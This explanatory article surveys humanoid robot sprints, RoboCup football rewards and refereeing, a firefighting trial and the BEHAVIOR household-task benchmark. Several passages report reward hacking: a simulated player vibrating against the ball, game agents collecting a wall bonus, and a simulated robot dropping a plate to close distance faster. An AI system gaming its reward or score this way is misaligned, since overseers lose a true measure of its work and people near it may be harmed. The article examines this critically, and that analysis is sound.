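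The organisers evidently expected the robots to hit the mat, since they put it there to stop them. The champion might well be able to brake given more room, although Hannover Messe's *An Ode to the Stability Algorithm* (2026) concludes that it "can't brake". The race did not require it to. Under the 2025 rules, the clock stopped when the robot's torso reached the line. If that was still the case in 2026, slowing down early would have made the robot's time worse, and a clean stop after the line would not have improved its result.

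The crashes in the final are therefore weak evidence of a judgment failure. They are not clearly reward hacking either, because the organisers wanted a fast 100 metres. A team that wanted a robot to work safely near people would need a different measure, since a robot can win this race and catch fire immediately afterwards. The training crash is stronger evidence of a judgment failure, because that robot was supposed to stop and had a zone to stop in. But a late command from an operator or a fault in a leg could also have made it hit the barrier.

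The causes of the other failures are just as unclear from video. In one clip collected in PetaPixel's *The Most Hilarious Bloopers From the Robot Games in China* (2026), a robot keeps veering off course and eventually collapses. It might have misread the lane markings or been compensating for a damaged joint. The Games' own social media account also posted clips of failures, with jokes but no explanations.

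### The OECD's incident entry

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the crashes before the Games in its public monitor of news reports about harm from AI. The monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, in which it could have done so. *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events*, the OECD's entry, classes the crashes as an "AI Incident", with harm to property and reputation.

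The classification is based on damage to property, in this case the robot itself. According to the entry, the robot was an AI system running autonomously, and its malfunction or failure to control its movement directly caused the damage. An AI system generated this reasoning, and according to a disclaimer on the page, the information does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members.

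Recording a broken robot as property damage is reasonable, but the entry implies too much certainty about the cause. It describes the running as autonomous, although the news accounts by Open Magazine and Wells do not establish who was in control. It lists object recognition and planning among the system's tasks, so a reader could think that one of them had failed. The entry also groups the track crashes with a robot thrashing at the World Robot Conference, a trade event in Beijing the same week. PetaPixel includes a clip of a robot there lying on its back and kicking its legs, with a caption that attributes this to a technical glitch.

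The entry covers the conference and the preparations for the Games, but not the Games themselves, so it leaves out the fires and collisions of the 100-metre races. A researcher could not measure failures of judgment just by counting the monitor's incidents, because a snapped motor shaft and a misread barrier can cause the same damage and receive the same label.

### What a sprint can show

Running at these speeds tests a robot's control. At 11.6 metres per second, a robot in the middle of a 1.22-metre-wide lane would reach the edge in about a second if its heading were off by three degrees. It has to detect and correct such errors while keeping its balance. The longer races also test whether motors and batteries can keep working, which was far from certain in 2025.

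A robot that runs autonomously has to do some perception itself. Xu Zhiyuan, an algorithm engineer at X-Humanoid, said in 2025 that the company's robot had to recognise its lane and cope with interference from its surroundings. In the relay, it also had to avoid obstacles ahead. An operator could otherwise do those things, so there is good reason to give robots credit for running without one.

A robot running in a clear lane has little to decide except when to slow down, swerve or stop, and the organisers made even those decisions easier. The 2025 track rules put an empty lane beside every robot and penalised a robot for leaving its lane only if it hindered another or took a shortcut on a bend. At the half marathon, barriers or strips of greenery separated the robots from the human runners. In the 2026 sprint, a mat stopped the robots.

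Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, called the half marathon a "stupid publicity stunt". He objected that the robots ran a course mapped in advance and did not interact with people. He argues more broadly that spectators who see a robot do one thing well assume it has the general competence of a person who could do the same.

Fern is less dismissive. He accepts that the robots were autonomous for that task, and compares them to early self-driving cars that could follow a lane. He would have found it more interesting to test whether one could get through an unfamiliar, crowded market without hitting anyone. Jonathan Hurst, who worked with Fern on an earlier running robot, sees the race as a sign that the field has reached the scale needed for harder work. His company has spent much of the past two years trying to make one humanoid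 safe to operate in a warehouse.

Brooks is right about what spectators should not infer, but "stunt" is too harsh for an event that showed which machines could run for an hour without overheating. Running fast also makes later failures of judgment more dangerous, so it is useful to know how quickly robots' speed is improving. The Games also included events that require more judgment, including football and a firefighting trial.

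Even the sprint could test more than it does. If the clock ran until the robot stopped inside a marked zone long enough for safe braking, teams would have to decide how fast their robots could safely cross the line. An official could also place a soft obstacle in a lane without telling the teams when. The times would be slower, but a robot that hit the obstacle would have failed at something the race was meant to test.

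## RoboCup players, their rewards and their referees

The best-known story of reward hacking in robot football comes from RoboCup's simulation league, where programs control eleven players a side on a virtual pitch. David Andre and Astro Teller built a team for the league in the late 1990s. According to the story, they rewarded a player for touching the ball, since a team needs possession to score, and the player learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could.

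The story became known through *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), which cites a personal communication, so readers have no log, code or reward table to check. Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe the team they took to the 1998 championship and mention no vibrating player. They bred the team by genetic programming, which scores a population of programs and then recombines and mutates the better ones. In their published scoring, a candidate team got credit for approaching the ball, kicking it, scoring and winning, among other things, and each item outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Kicking was worth at most a hundredth of a point and a goal was worth a full point, so vibrating would have been almost worthless. Perhaps the vibrating player came from an earlier version of the reward and prompted this ranking,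 but nothing in their paper confirms it.

*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) gives a first-hand account of the same problem in a video game. The developers wanted their simulated skaters to use the walls of the track, so they rewarded the ball carrier with up to 0.003 points for skating high on the wall, compared with 2 points for scoring. The skaters stopped playing the game and collected the wall bonus instead. The vibrating player is therefore plausible, though the evidence for it is thin.

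### Why touching can pay better than scoring

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise the total reward it can expect. Designers usually discount later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away counts for only γᵗ of its face value, with γ a little below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and a vibrating player earns one point on every second step. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Its total is

$$1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99^2} \approx 50$$

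If rewards are discounted by 1% per step, a goal worth 10 points that takes 50 steps to score is worth 10 × 0.99⁵⁰, or about 6 points, at the start. Even if the player also earns a point on every second step on the way to goal, and the run ends when it scores, its total is only about 26. The goal would have to be worth more than 50 points before scoring was better than continuing to collect the smaller rewards. The learning has worked correctly in this example, but the designer has made the smaller rewards worth more in total than the goal.

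A designer could drop the hint and reward only goals, but a beginner that moves at random may never score and so would have nothing to learn from. Ng and colleagues worked out which hints are safe to add. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. Whenever the player moves from *s* to a new situation *s′*, it receives the bonus

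$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

If the potential is 1 when the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise, moving onto the ball gives a reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Moving off it one step later gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99. The two rewards cancel exactly, so the player gains nothing by vibrating against the ball, however long it does so.

The same cancellation happens on any route. Over *T* steps the discounted bonuses add up to

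$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because each step's first term cancels the next step's second term. In a run without end, the term with γᵀ shrinks to nothing. Every policy is then left with −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the player started, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. If the run does end, the designer has to set the potential of every final situation to zero to get the same result.

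The γ in the formula is easy to overlook. Without it, a player would gain 1 point for moving onto the ball and lose 0.99, after discounting, for moving off. Each touch would then earn a net 0.01 points. A goal would still earn more, at 6 points, but vibrating against the ball forever would earn about half a point in total.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have still relied on simpler bonuses without the guarantee. Bonuses can also do harm that is less obvious than vibrating. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021), researchers added bonuses meant to encourage teamwork. The simulated players moved and controlled the ball about as well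 as before, but the ball's average speed towards the opponents' goal fell by about 30%, and the team performed worse overall.

Potential-based shaping cannot fix a wrong main reward. If the main reward counts only goals, the best policy may include knocking over the goalkeeper. Adding a potential-based bonus will not change that, because such bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy the same.

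### The reward behind a championship team

The Tsinghua University team Hephaestus used shaping of this kind on real robots. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, describe a policy that controls a 1.2-metre humanoid as it looks for the ball, walks to it and kicks. They trained it in simulation, on a pitch with one robot and one ball. The reward had 17 components, including these:

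| What the robot did | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moved closer to the ball | 50 |
| Moved the ball closer to the goal | 500 |
| Scored | 15 |
| Stayed operational for another step | 3 |
| Moved its foot sideways while touching the ball | 20 |
| Stayed almost motionless for a second | −100 |
| Fell | −1,000 |

The first two components are potential-based, with distance as the potential, so stepping back and forth beside the ball earns the robot nothing. Wang and colleagues write that this form guaranteed that the learned behaviour stayed directed at scoring, but this claim is too strong because the guarantee does not cover the other components. The bonus for moving a foot sideways against the ball is fairly similar to the reward in the vibrating story. It was meant to make the robot kick with the arch of its foot, as people do, but a robot could in principle collect it by tapping the ball to and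 fro.

The robots evidently did not settle for tapping the ball. The team, which used the policy as one module of its software, won its division at RoboCup 2025 and the football at that year's Beijing games, scoring 76 goals and conceding 11. The large reward for moving the ball towards goal probably outweighed any reward for tapping it. The designers also penalised standing still, presumably because a robot could otherwise collect the reward for staying operational without moving.

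### What the referees correct

Players in a real match have a main reward too, which is the result. Referees add penalties for things that the result leaves out.

The Humanoid Soccer League held its first world championship in Incheon, South Korea, from 30 June to 6 July 2026. RoboCup formed the league by merging the Humanoid League with the Standard Platform League, where every team used the same small robot, the NAO. The robots play autonomously in small, middle and large divisions. *#RoboCup2026* (Smith, 2026) lists the winners as Invic from Wuhan University, B-Human from Bremen and Hephaestus. B-Human won its final 6–0 against HTWK Robots from Leipzig. Hephaestus was tied 1–1 with China Agricultural University's team at half-time and won 6–2, according to Tsinghua University (2026).

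Falling is the most common problem the rules have to deal with. In the Standard Platform League, referees removed a robot from the pitch for a set time if it could not stand up by itself, as Reichenberg and Laue (2025) explain in *Stand Up, NAO!*. If only the match result counted, a team could leave a fallen robot in front of its own goal, where it would block shots. The penalty gave teams a reason to work on making their robots get up. No two-legged robot managed to get up after falling at the 2015 DARPA finals.

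The rule history of RoboCup's Small Size League, which uses wheeled robots, shows that officials have tightened the rules on contact. They made pushing a foul wherever the ball is, which removes the incentive to shove defenders aside before the ball arrives. They also made tipping over and dropping parts fouls, which penalises teams for fragile or unstable robots. A team gets a yellow card for every third foul of any type, so it cannot avoid a card by varying its offences, though it can commit two fouls without getting one.

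Organisers sometimes waive a rule because the robots are not ready for it. At a three-a-side humanoid tournament in Beijing in June 2025, they did not penalise some non-malicious collisions, because the robots were still poor at avoiding moving obstacles, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*. This kept the matches going, but a team that had spent months teaching its robots to avoid others would have gained less from that work. Those robots reached about 1 metre per second. A year later, B-Human's robots walked at up to 2 metres per second, which strengthens the case for penalising collisions.

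A robot that stands still commits few fouls, so when contact is penalised, it needs another incentive to play. In training, Hephaestus used the penalty for standing still. At Incheon, the kick-off procedure also discouraged waiting. Under RoboCup's *HSL Rules Draft Update* (2026), robots were to start when they heard the referee's whistle, and the radio signal that play had begun came ten seconds later. A robot that missed the whistle would lose those ten seconds but could still take part.

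Some safety measures are separate from scoring. Teams at Incheon had to present their robots for inspection before playing. B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) describes a wireless emergency switch the team built to halt its robots during development and practice matches. The league's technical committee also told teams that work on safety would be "especially welcome" in an optional research challenge (RoboCup, 2026), but the prize went to a camera system for analysing matches.

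A penalty may not stop a team from behaving badly, or a training procedure from producing bad behaviour, if the behaviour gains more than the penalty takes away. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes one-against-one play between small humanoids. The policy gained 1,000 points for a goal and lost up to one point per step for moving towards an opponent less than a metre away, a penalty meant to discourage fouls. Before discounting, a player could therefore walk straight at its opponent for almost a thousand steps and still make a net gain if it scored. The penalty would be much less effective at discouraging shoving when the shoving led to a goal.

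Like the OECD's list of incidents, a count of penalties does not separate misjudgments from mechanical faults. *B-Human '26* (Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues, 2026) reports that B-Human received the fewest penalties of any team at Incheon, 0.4 per game, or about three in eight games.

According to RoboCup, teams in the old Humanoid League elected part of the technical committee and voted on rules at yearly meetings. Teams know the loopholes best, so this is a sensible way to find out how a rule fails in practice. It also gives them a say over penalties that would count against them.

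### Misjudgments on the pitch

The University of Texas at Austin's team came fourth of 22 in Incheon and published some of its mistakes. The clearest was a failure of judgment at free kicks, when the rules required an indirect kick and the robot repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate even though it had none on the pitch. UT Austin (2026) says that more testing in simulation would have saved time spent on such errors.

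B-Human designed its software to handle missing players, since referees can send any robot off. Each formation lists the positions to leave empty when the team is short, and the remaining robots cover larger areas of the pitch to fill the gap. UT Austin's programmers, by contrast, seem to have written the free kick for a full team.

UT Austin's strikers also spent so long lining up with the ball and the goal that defenders had time to block the shot. The robots may well have perceived the scene correctly; the fault was that their software put accuracy ahead of speed. Wang and colleagues measured a similar delay in a hand-written strategy from the runner-up team in the RoboCup Humanoid League. When the robot had to send the ball back the way it had come, that strategy took about 5 seconds to reach and kick a ball 1.5 metres away. Their learned policy took about 1.5 seconds from any direction,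 because it adjusted its steps on the way and kicked as part of the last one. They ran only five tests per direction, but the gap is large.

Finding the ball is hard for the robots. UT Austin's robots had more trouble locating themselves and the ball at Incheon than at home, because the pitch was larger and more open. RoboCup's 2025 rules for adult-sized humanoids also banned lidar and multiple-camera systems, to keep the robots' senses roughly human. In the last second before a kick, the Hephaestus camera system estimated the ball's position with an error of 34 centimetres, which is longer than the robot's 23-centimetre foot. The policy reduced the error to 19 centimetres by combining a second's worth of observations.

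That short memory has a limit. When Wang and colleagues hid the ball from the simulated robot for up to 0.3 seconds just before a kick, it still kicked the ball in more than 90% of trials. With longer gaps, it failed to kick in about 40%. A real robot that lost sight of the ball for about 0.6 seconds began turning to search for it. Wang and colleagues think the policy treated the ball as having left the camera's view. If so, the robot misread its situation and turned away from a ball that was still in front of it. A human player whose view was blocked for half a second would assume the ball was roughly where it had been.

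Teammates can also get in each other's way, and B-Human accepts some of this risk. Each of its robots estimates how soon every teammate could get behind the ball, and goes for the ball if it expects to be first. The robots do this separately, using positions that their teammates send by radio, so two robots can reach different answers about who is first. The comparison also excludes any teammate that reports the ball in a different place, so the two may chase the ball in different places. Hasselbring and colleagues tuned the system to prefer two robots chasing the ball over none. That is reasonable, since the opponents may score from a loose ball that nobody chases, while two robots converging on one usually lose some time. The researchers don't report how often teammates collide.

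The policy that Hephaestus trained gives a robot even less help in avoiding others, because its inputs describe only the ball and the goal. Training simulated contact with opponents as random shoves, so the policy learned to stay upright when hit but could not learn to keep clear of other robots. Any avoidance in a match would have to come from other parts of the team's software.

Getting up is particularly risky. Reichenberg and Laue report that robots sometimes walk or fall into one that is trying to stand, which can trap its arms and spoil the attempt. Their routine for the NAO compares the arms' requested and measured positions and checks the body's tilt. If an arm is stuck, the robot frees it or goes back a step in the routine. If the body is unstable, the robot lets itself fall gently and starts again. They describe no check for another robot standing close by, so a robot could follow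 the routine correctly and still rise into an opponent. The driverless cars' recovery routines had the same gap. Such collisions did little damage when the robots were NAOs, but B-Human's current robots are about twice as tall and more than three times as heavy.

The routine does allow the robot to abstain. After several failed attempts, or if it detects a dead motor, the robot stops trying and waits for help. B-Human's robots used to break joints and gears regularly during these movements, but Reichenberg and Laue say this has not happened since 2018. Giving up early brings little extra penalty, because the referees remove the robot for a while whether it gives up or keeps failing.

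### Who found the trick

When a robot exploits a rule or a reward, the fix depends on how it got the trick. If a programmer wrote it, the organisers can change the rule and the programmer will change the code. If the robot learned it in training, the team has to change the reward or the simulation, and may not know about the trick until the robot uses it in a match.

Andre and Teller's 1998 team learned an offside trap while its programs were evolving against the 1997 champions. In this trap, defenders position themselves so that attackers are caught in an illegal position. In the competition, it earned the team a draw against a much stronger opponent, the eventual winner of their group. Andre and Teller present the trap as unlike human play, although human defenders have used it for generations. Using the offside rule to their advantage was not reward hacking, because the trap is a legitimate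 way to defend and a draw against a stronger team is a good result.

The leading humanoid teams of 2025 and 2026 trained their robots in a way that makes them unlikely to discover how to exploit the rules. Hephaestus trained its policy in a simulation with no referee or opponent, so the policy had no rule to exploit. B-Human's robots learned to walk, kick and stand up, but people wrote the code that chooses formations and decides who goes for the ball. If either team's robots exploited a match rule, the idea would almost certainly have come from a person.

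The published accounts from B-Human, Hephaestus and UT Austin do not describe any such exploit. This is weak evidence, since a team that had found a loophole would have good reason not to publish it. B-Human's change log does describe code written to obey a rule. After a free kick, the kicker may not touch the ball again until another player has. For a few seconds, B-Human's software adds a large delay to the kicker's estimated time to reach the ball, so a teammate goes for it instead.

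Training did expose weaknesses in the simulation. Wang and colleagues included a reward for moving like a person, based on recordings of about 76 seconds of human walking and 30 seconds of kicking. When they trained a policy without it, the robot kicked with aggressive movements and rapidly alternating steps. They warn that such a policy can score highly in simulation with physically implausible motions. This is the closest case in their work to the vibrating player, and it is better documented. They found it in a deliberate comparison, before it could cause trouble in a match.

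In another comparison, a robot trained without a term that encouraged symmetry was merely clumsy. It kicked almost entirely with one foot and walked round the ball when the ball was on the wrong side. This slowed the robot down, so nothing suggests that it was exploiting the reward. A third odd behaviour improved the robot's play. When the goal was behind it, the robot learned to pivot on one foot and hook the ball sideways, a kick nobody had shown it. Strange movement alone is a poor sign of reward hacking, as Tien Kung Omni's raised arms also showed.

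### Repeated matches and shared code

A single football result is weak evidence about software, because one lucky bounce can decide it. But RoboCup teams play each other repeatedly, and in 2026 the middle division's results were better evidence still because its teams all used the same model of robot, according to DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions*. B-Human played HTWK Robots six times in four competitions that year, in official matches with three or five players a side, and won all six by a combined score of 53–6. The last two matches were finals in Beijing in August, which B-Human won 9–0 and 13–3, as DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports.

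Neither luck nor the choice of robot can explain that record, but it is less clear which part of the software was responsible. DFKI, the research centre that runs the team with the University of Bremen, credits B-Human's own walking and kicking, since many rivals used movements supplied by the manufacturer. Hasselbring and colleagues also credit the passing and teamwork they had developed on the NAO. A match tests both together, so separating their effects would require someone to play B-Human's tactics with the manufacturer's walk. That has become possible because B-Human (2026) publishes most of its code every year.

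Other teams have already used that code, creating something like an experiment. Reichenberg and Laue counted robots' attempts to stand up in videos of several tournaments. RoboÉireann and SPQR Team both used B-Human's routine, while HTWK Robots used its own. Each entry gives the success rate and the number of attempts.

| Event | B-Human | RoboÉireann | SPQR Team | HTWK Robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
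| RoboCup 2019 | 97.5% of 81 | – | – | 73.2% of 153 |
| German event, 2022 | 98.1% of 105 | 97.7% of 128 | 87.0% of 123 | 75.5% of 241 |
| RoboCup 2024 | 81.7% of 180 | 91.8% of 354 | – | 64.5% of 741 |
| German Open 2025 | 97.7% of 131 | – | 89.9% of 407 | 69.1% of 686 |

Teams that borrowed the routine did much better than HTWK Robots, using robots that the routine's developers had never adjusted. This is good evidence that the routine itself works, and better evidence than B-Human's own results. The counts come from the developers, who had an interest in the outcome, but they published more detailed figures, and the attempts took place in public.

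The 2024 figures help to separate the effects of software from those of wear. RoboÉireann was using B-Human's code from 2021 and succeeded more often than B-Human did. Most of B-Human's failures came from its two most worn robots, and without them its success rate would have been around 90%, so old joints were a large part of the problem. The following year, B-Human changed its software but kept the same ageing robots, and its success rate rose to 97.7%. The new software must therefore have worked better with worn joints.

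The 2022 result is more puzzling. RoboÉireann and SPQR Team took part remotely, using the same code base and mostly the same robots from a shared pool, yet SPQR Team failed 13% of the time and RoboÉireann only 2%. Reichenberg and Laue could not explain the difference, and nobody else has, even with the code, robots and videos available. The two teams' robots may have fallen in different ways, or opponents may have walked into one team's robots more often.

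## Practical tasks for humanoids and household robots

A football robot can detect a fall from the tilt of its body. Detecting that a gripper has closed on nothing or that a valve is still half open is harder, and a robot that misses such an error will carry on with a job that has already gone wrong. Two competitions that score useful work test whether robots catch these errors. One is a firefighting trial in Beijing with real robots, but there is little evidence about why they failed. The other is a simulated household contest whose entrants have described their failures in detail.

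### Firefighting in the rain

On 16 August 2026 the World Humanoid Robot Games, better known for sprints and football, held a firefighting event at a real fire station. Sun (2026), in *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG*, reports that 23 teams entered, and that three of the 12 that competed that day finished. Sun gives no results for the other eleven. Each robot had 30 minutes to do the following:

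1. Identify two mock hazardous substances, placed at random, and report their types to the judges by sending back images.
2. Find three open valves of different types, chosen at random, and close them.
3. Find the fire and an extinguisher, and spray until the fire was out.

It is unclear at which step most of the nine unsuccessful robots failed. The Tiangong team's robot completed one of the three tasks. The team's representative, Jin Chenran, said failures provide data on why a robot did not recognise an object or why its planner chose the wrong path. If Jin meant Tiangong's own run, the robot misread its situation, but Jin may have been speaking generally. A representative of another team, UniX AI, blamed rain and changing light for several of the failures.

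UniX AI's robot finished, although its hand needed two attempts to line up with the extinguisher. Its engineers had allowed it up to three attempts, but it would not make a second if it saw white smoke, presumably the extinguisher's discharge, after the first. This check is sensible, but it shows only that the extinguisher went off, not that the fire was out. Steam or smoke from the fire could also look similar to a camera.

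It is also unclear how much people controlled the robots. Sun saw team members in virtual-reality headsets adjusting their robots remotely shortly before their runs. IT Home's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会模拟消防救援比赛* (2026), a Chinese summary of Sun's article, reports that some teams also did this during the tasks. Sun does not report that, but the claim may come from Sun's explanation that such headsets let an operator guide a robot in real time. If people were steering the robots during the tasks, they may have caused some of the failures.

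eWeek's *23 Humanoid Robot Teams Test Firefighting Skills* (2026) suggests that recognising a failed action and trying again may matter as much as succeeding first time. That is probably right for a fire, but a count of finishers cannot measure it.

### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford's Vision and Learning Lab, takes place entirely in simulation. No motor can break and nobody steers the robot during a run, so a failure comes from the team's software or the simulator. The first edition, at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025, had 50 tasks, such as turning on a radio or cooking hot dogs. The second, in November 2026, had 100. In both years, the standard robot had two arms, a wheeled base and three cameras. The organisers supplied 200 recordings of people teleoperating the robot through each task, and tested each team's software on the same tasks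 with the robot and objects in different starting positions.

Each task has a formal list of goal conditions, such as "the jar is in the cabinet" or "the fridge is closed". BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines the score for a run as

$$Q = \frac{\text{number of goal conditions true at the end of the run}}{\text{total number of goal conditions}}$$

The organisers rank teams by their average Q. The 2025 results come from BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 results come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), whose team, IF1001, came second. All the results are from hidden tests.

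| Year | Team | Average Q | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Robot Learning Collective | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025 | Comet | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2026 | The North Star | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026 | IF1001 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 | Cyber | 0.596 | 39.6% |

On the original 50 tasks, IF1001 completed 38.1% in public tests, against 11.2% for the 2025 winner, so the improvement was not simply due to easier new tasks. IF1001 also had less time, because the limit had fallen from twice the average human time to one and a half times.

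A completed task scores 1, so subtracting the completion rate from Q gives the partial credit earned on unfinished tasks. Partial credit made up just over half of the winner's score in 2025 and about 29% in 2026. On some tasks, it made up the whole score. IF1001's robot never completed the toy pickup task in 30 runs over three rounds of public tests, but its average score in each round was between 0.42 and 0.50.

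The organisers prefer Q because it separates teams more smoothly than a success rate, which is a good reason when most runs fail. But Q can rank teams in a different order than success rate does. In the public tests of 2025, the three teams ranked just below Robot Learning Collective all completed more tasks than it did. One of them, Comet, had not finished its evaluation, and in the hidden tests Robot Learning Collective led on both Q and success rate.

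### Closing the gripper on nothing

Robot Learning Collective was a team of three independent researchers. Their paper, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025), describes a policy that takes in camera images and the robot's joint positions and produces the next 30 actions, about a second of movement. The robot carries out most of these actions before the policy produces another set from new images and joint positions. The team trained the policy by imitation, adjusting it until its actions resembled what the human operators had done in similar situations.

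The recordings show those operators making almost no mistakes, because when one failed a step, the simulation went back to the start of that step and the failure was not recorded. In the training data, therefore, a gripper that has closed on a cup nearly always holds it, and the next movement is to lift it. During training, a policy gains nothing by checking whether the grasp succeeded. After a missed grasp, it can go on to lift and carry with an empty hand, or it can stall because the situation is so unlike its training.

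Larchenko and colleagues found that stalling was one of the most common failures across all tasks. The gripper closed on air and stayed closed, because the recordings hardly ever showed a gripper reopening. They fixed this with a hand-written rule. If the gripper was closed at a stage of the task where it had never been closed in the recordings, the software assumed a missed grasp and opened it. This returned the policy to a familiar situation, with an open gripper near an object, so it could try again. The rule roughly doubled the success rate on selected tasks where grasping was a common problem.

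A gripper also closes fully when the robot uses it to press a button, so in 2026 the team let it stay shut wherever it was fully closed for at least half a second in more than 15% of the recordings. IF1001 used similar rules. Such rules take little compute and work well, but they can't detect when the robot has picked up the wrong object.

A second addition dealt with scenes that look alike. A robot lifting a radio at the start of a task has almost the same view as one putting it back at the end. The policy therefore estimated which stage the task had reached, and the software kept the last three estimates. The robot moved on to the next stage if two of the three estimates supported doing so, but went back to repeat a stage only if all three did.

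For the radio, an extra rule sent the robot back two stages if it reached the final stage without success. The evaluation ends a run as soon as every goal condition is true, so the software could infer from a continuing run that something was unfinished, but a robot in a real home would have no such signal.

The team labelled the causes of failure on 15 of the 50 tasks. Clumsiness accounted for about a third. Another common problem was doing steps in the wrong order, which included stopping too early. The team traced much of this to the ends of the recordings, where operators had carried on after completing the task. The policy also learned from those stretches and sometimes acted as if the task were over when it was not.

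*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes how an enlarged team removed those endings for the next edition. On ten tasks that the team reviewed in both years, full success rose from 20% to 36%, and failures from doing steps in the wrong order fell by about half. Other changes to the training may have helped. Failures from clumsiness did not decline, partly because more runs lasted long enough to reach the difficult steps.

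When the robot had to box up books, it sometimes reached for the books before it had positioned the box. The team checked that its estimate of the task's stage was correct, but the policy did not act on that estimate.

The 2026 policy also recovered from mistakes more often, although its training still included no examples of recovery. In one run it dropped a beetroot, picked it up and continued. In another it put a rubbish bin down too early, then dropped a can straight into it, skipping the usual step of picking up the bin. In 2025, policies trained on a single task did not try to recover, so the team credits the improvement to the wider range of situations in the training data. The result is encouraging, but it is based on watching runs, and the team gives no count of successful recoveries.

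### The stove and the score

For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eight robotics experts review 500 recordings of the 2025 winning policy. Failed grasps were the most common error. The robot also often hit furniture and objects it was not handling, and in some runs it put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. The paper's main criticism is that the score counts only the final state, so a robot can drop a dish on the way to the cupboard and still get full credit for putting it there.

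In an invented example, a robot has to serve soup, and the task has five goal conditions: the soup is cooked, it is in a bowl, the bowl is on the table, a spoon is beside it, and the fridge is closed. Robot A meets the first four but leaves the fridge open and the stove on. It scores 4/5, or 0.8. Robot B cooks the soup and closes the fridge but then cannot find the bowl, so it switches off the stove and stops. It scores 2/5, or 0.4.

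The official definition allows this ranking whenever a task's goal conditions omit the stove. The rules list no deduction for danger or damage. The only metrics besides Q are time, distance travelled and hand movement, which serve as tiebreakers.

BEHAVIOR's *Task 46* very probably has this gap. It tells the robot to cook six slices of bacon on the stove and make sure that the fridge is closed, but does not mention switching off the stove. He and colleagues report scores for this task, each averaged over ten runs, and all of them fit a list of exactly seven conditions. The six cooked slices and the closed fridge would account for all seven, so none would check whether the stove is off.

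Adding "the stove is off" as a sixth condition in the soup example would not change the winner. Robot A, which left the stove on, would score 4/6 and Robot B 3/6. Every condition counts equally, however dangerous it is to fail. To put Robot B ahead, the organisers would have to give the stove condition more weight or give no credit to a run that ends dangerously.

The evaluation makes this worse by stopping once the last slice is cooked and the fridge is closed, so a robot that would have switched off the stove next never gets the chance. Cutting the recordings at the moment of success was a sensible way to stop robots finishing early, but it would also remove any footage of a person switching off the stove afterwards.

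Rasouli and colleagues propose a safety score that cancels the credit for an object if the robot drops it or leaves it tilted by more than 30 degrees. A robot that puts three appliances in a cabinet but leaves the door open meets three of four conditions, for a Q of 0.75. If it dropped an appliance on the way, its safety score is 0.5. A second version adds conditions for objects, such as chopping boards, that the robot uses but does not have to deliver. The two versions would register much of the damage in the recordings, but not a stove left on, because nothing is dropped or tilted.

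Robot Learning Collective and IF1001 trained their policies to imitate recorded runs, not to search for ways to raise Q. Reinforcement learning does search for a higher score, and *OopsieVerse* (2026), a safety benchmark for simulated robots, includes a clear case of reward hacking. Researchers rewarded a policy for bringing a plate close to its target on a counter, with a large bonus for success. The policy learned to drop the plate, because that reduced the distance fastest. When the researchers added a penalty for damage, it put the plate down more gently. A completion rate alone can also leave out most of the damage. When the researchers tested an existing model, GR00T, on four kitchen tasks, it completed 73% of its runs but only 18% safely.

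### Watching for failure

BEHAVIOR neither penalizes nor rewards a robot for stopping early, but a robot that stops loses the chance to meet more conditions. It also has no operators to help it, unlike the robot that froze and handed over to its operators at the 2015 DARPA finals. A robot in BEHAVIOR therefore usually does best to keep trying until time runs out.

Better failure detection could raise completion rates a lot. When He and colleagues took the best result for each starting position from all their past tests, their completion rate rose from about 41% to 79.5%. The rules rightly forbid teams from submitting results picked this way, but the gap suggests that the software can often do a task that it fails on a given attempt. A robot that noticed its failure could try again and close some of that gap. It would gain less than the figures imply, because the past attempts used different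 settings and each began with a fresh kitchen, while a real robot has to retry with the onion already cut or the glass already broken.

Larchenko and colleagues tried adding a separate monitor in 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI language model, watched the robot's cameras at one frame per second. If the robot's control policy stopped making progress, for instance by repeatedly failing the same grasp, Sol described a way to recover and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, took control for up to 30 seconds. At first Sol reviewed only the last ten seconds of video, which was too short to detect failures that developed slowly, so the team extended the window to 30 seconds.

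The team could not attribute any gain to the monitor. On one task, two monitored runs scored 0.67, against 0.17 for the policy alone, but in one of those runs Astra never took over. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, all eight monitored runs scored zero. After each recovery, control went back to a policy that could not do the precise step, so noticing the failure only led the robot to repeat a movement that did not work.

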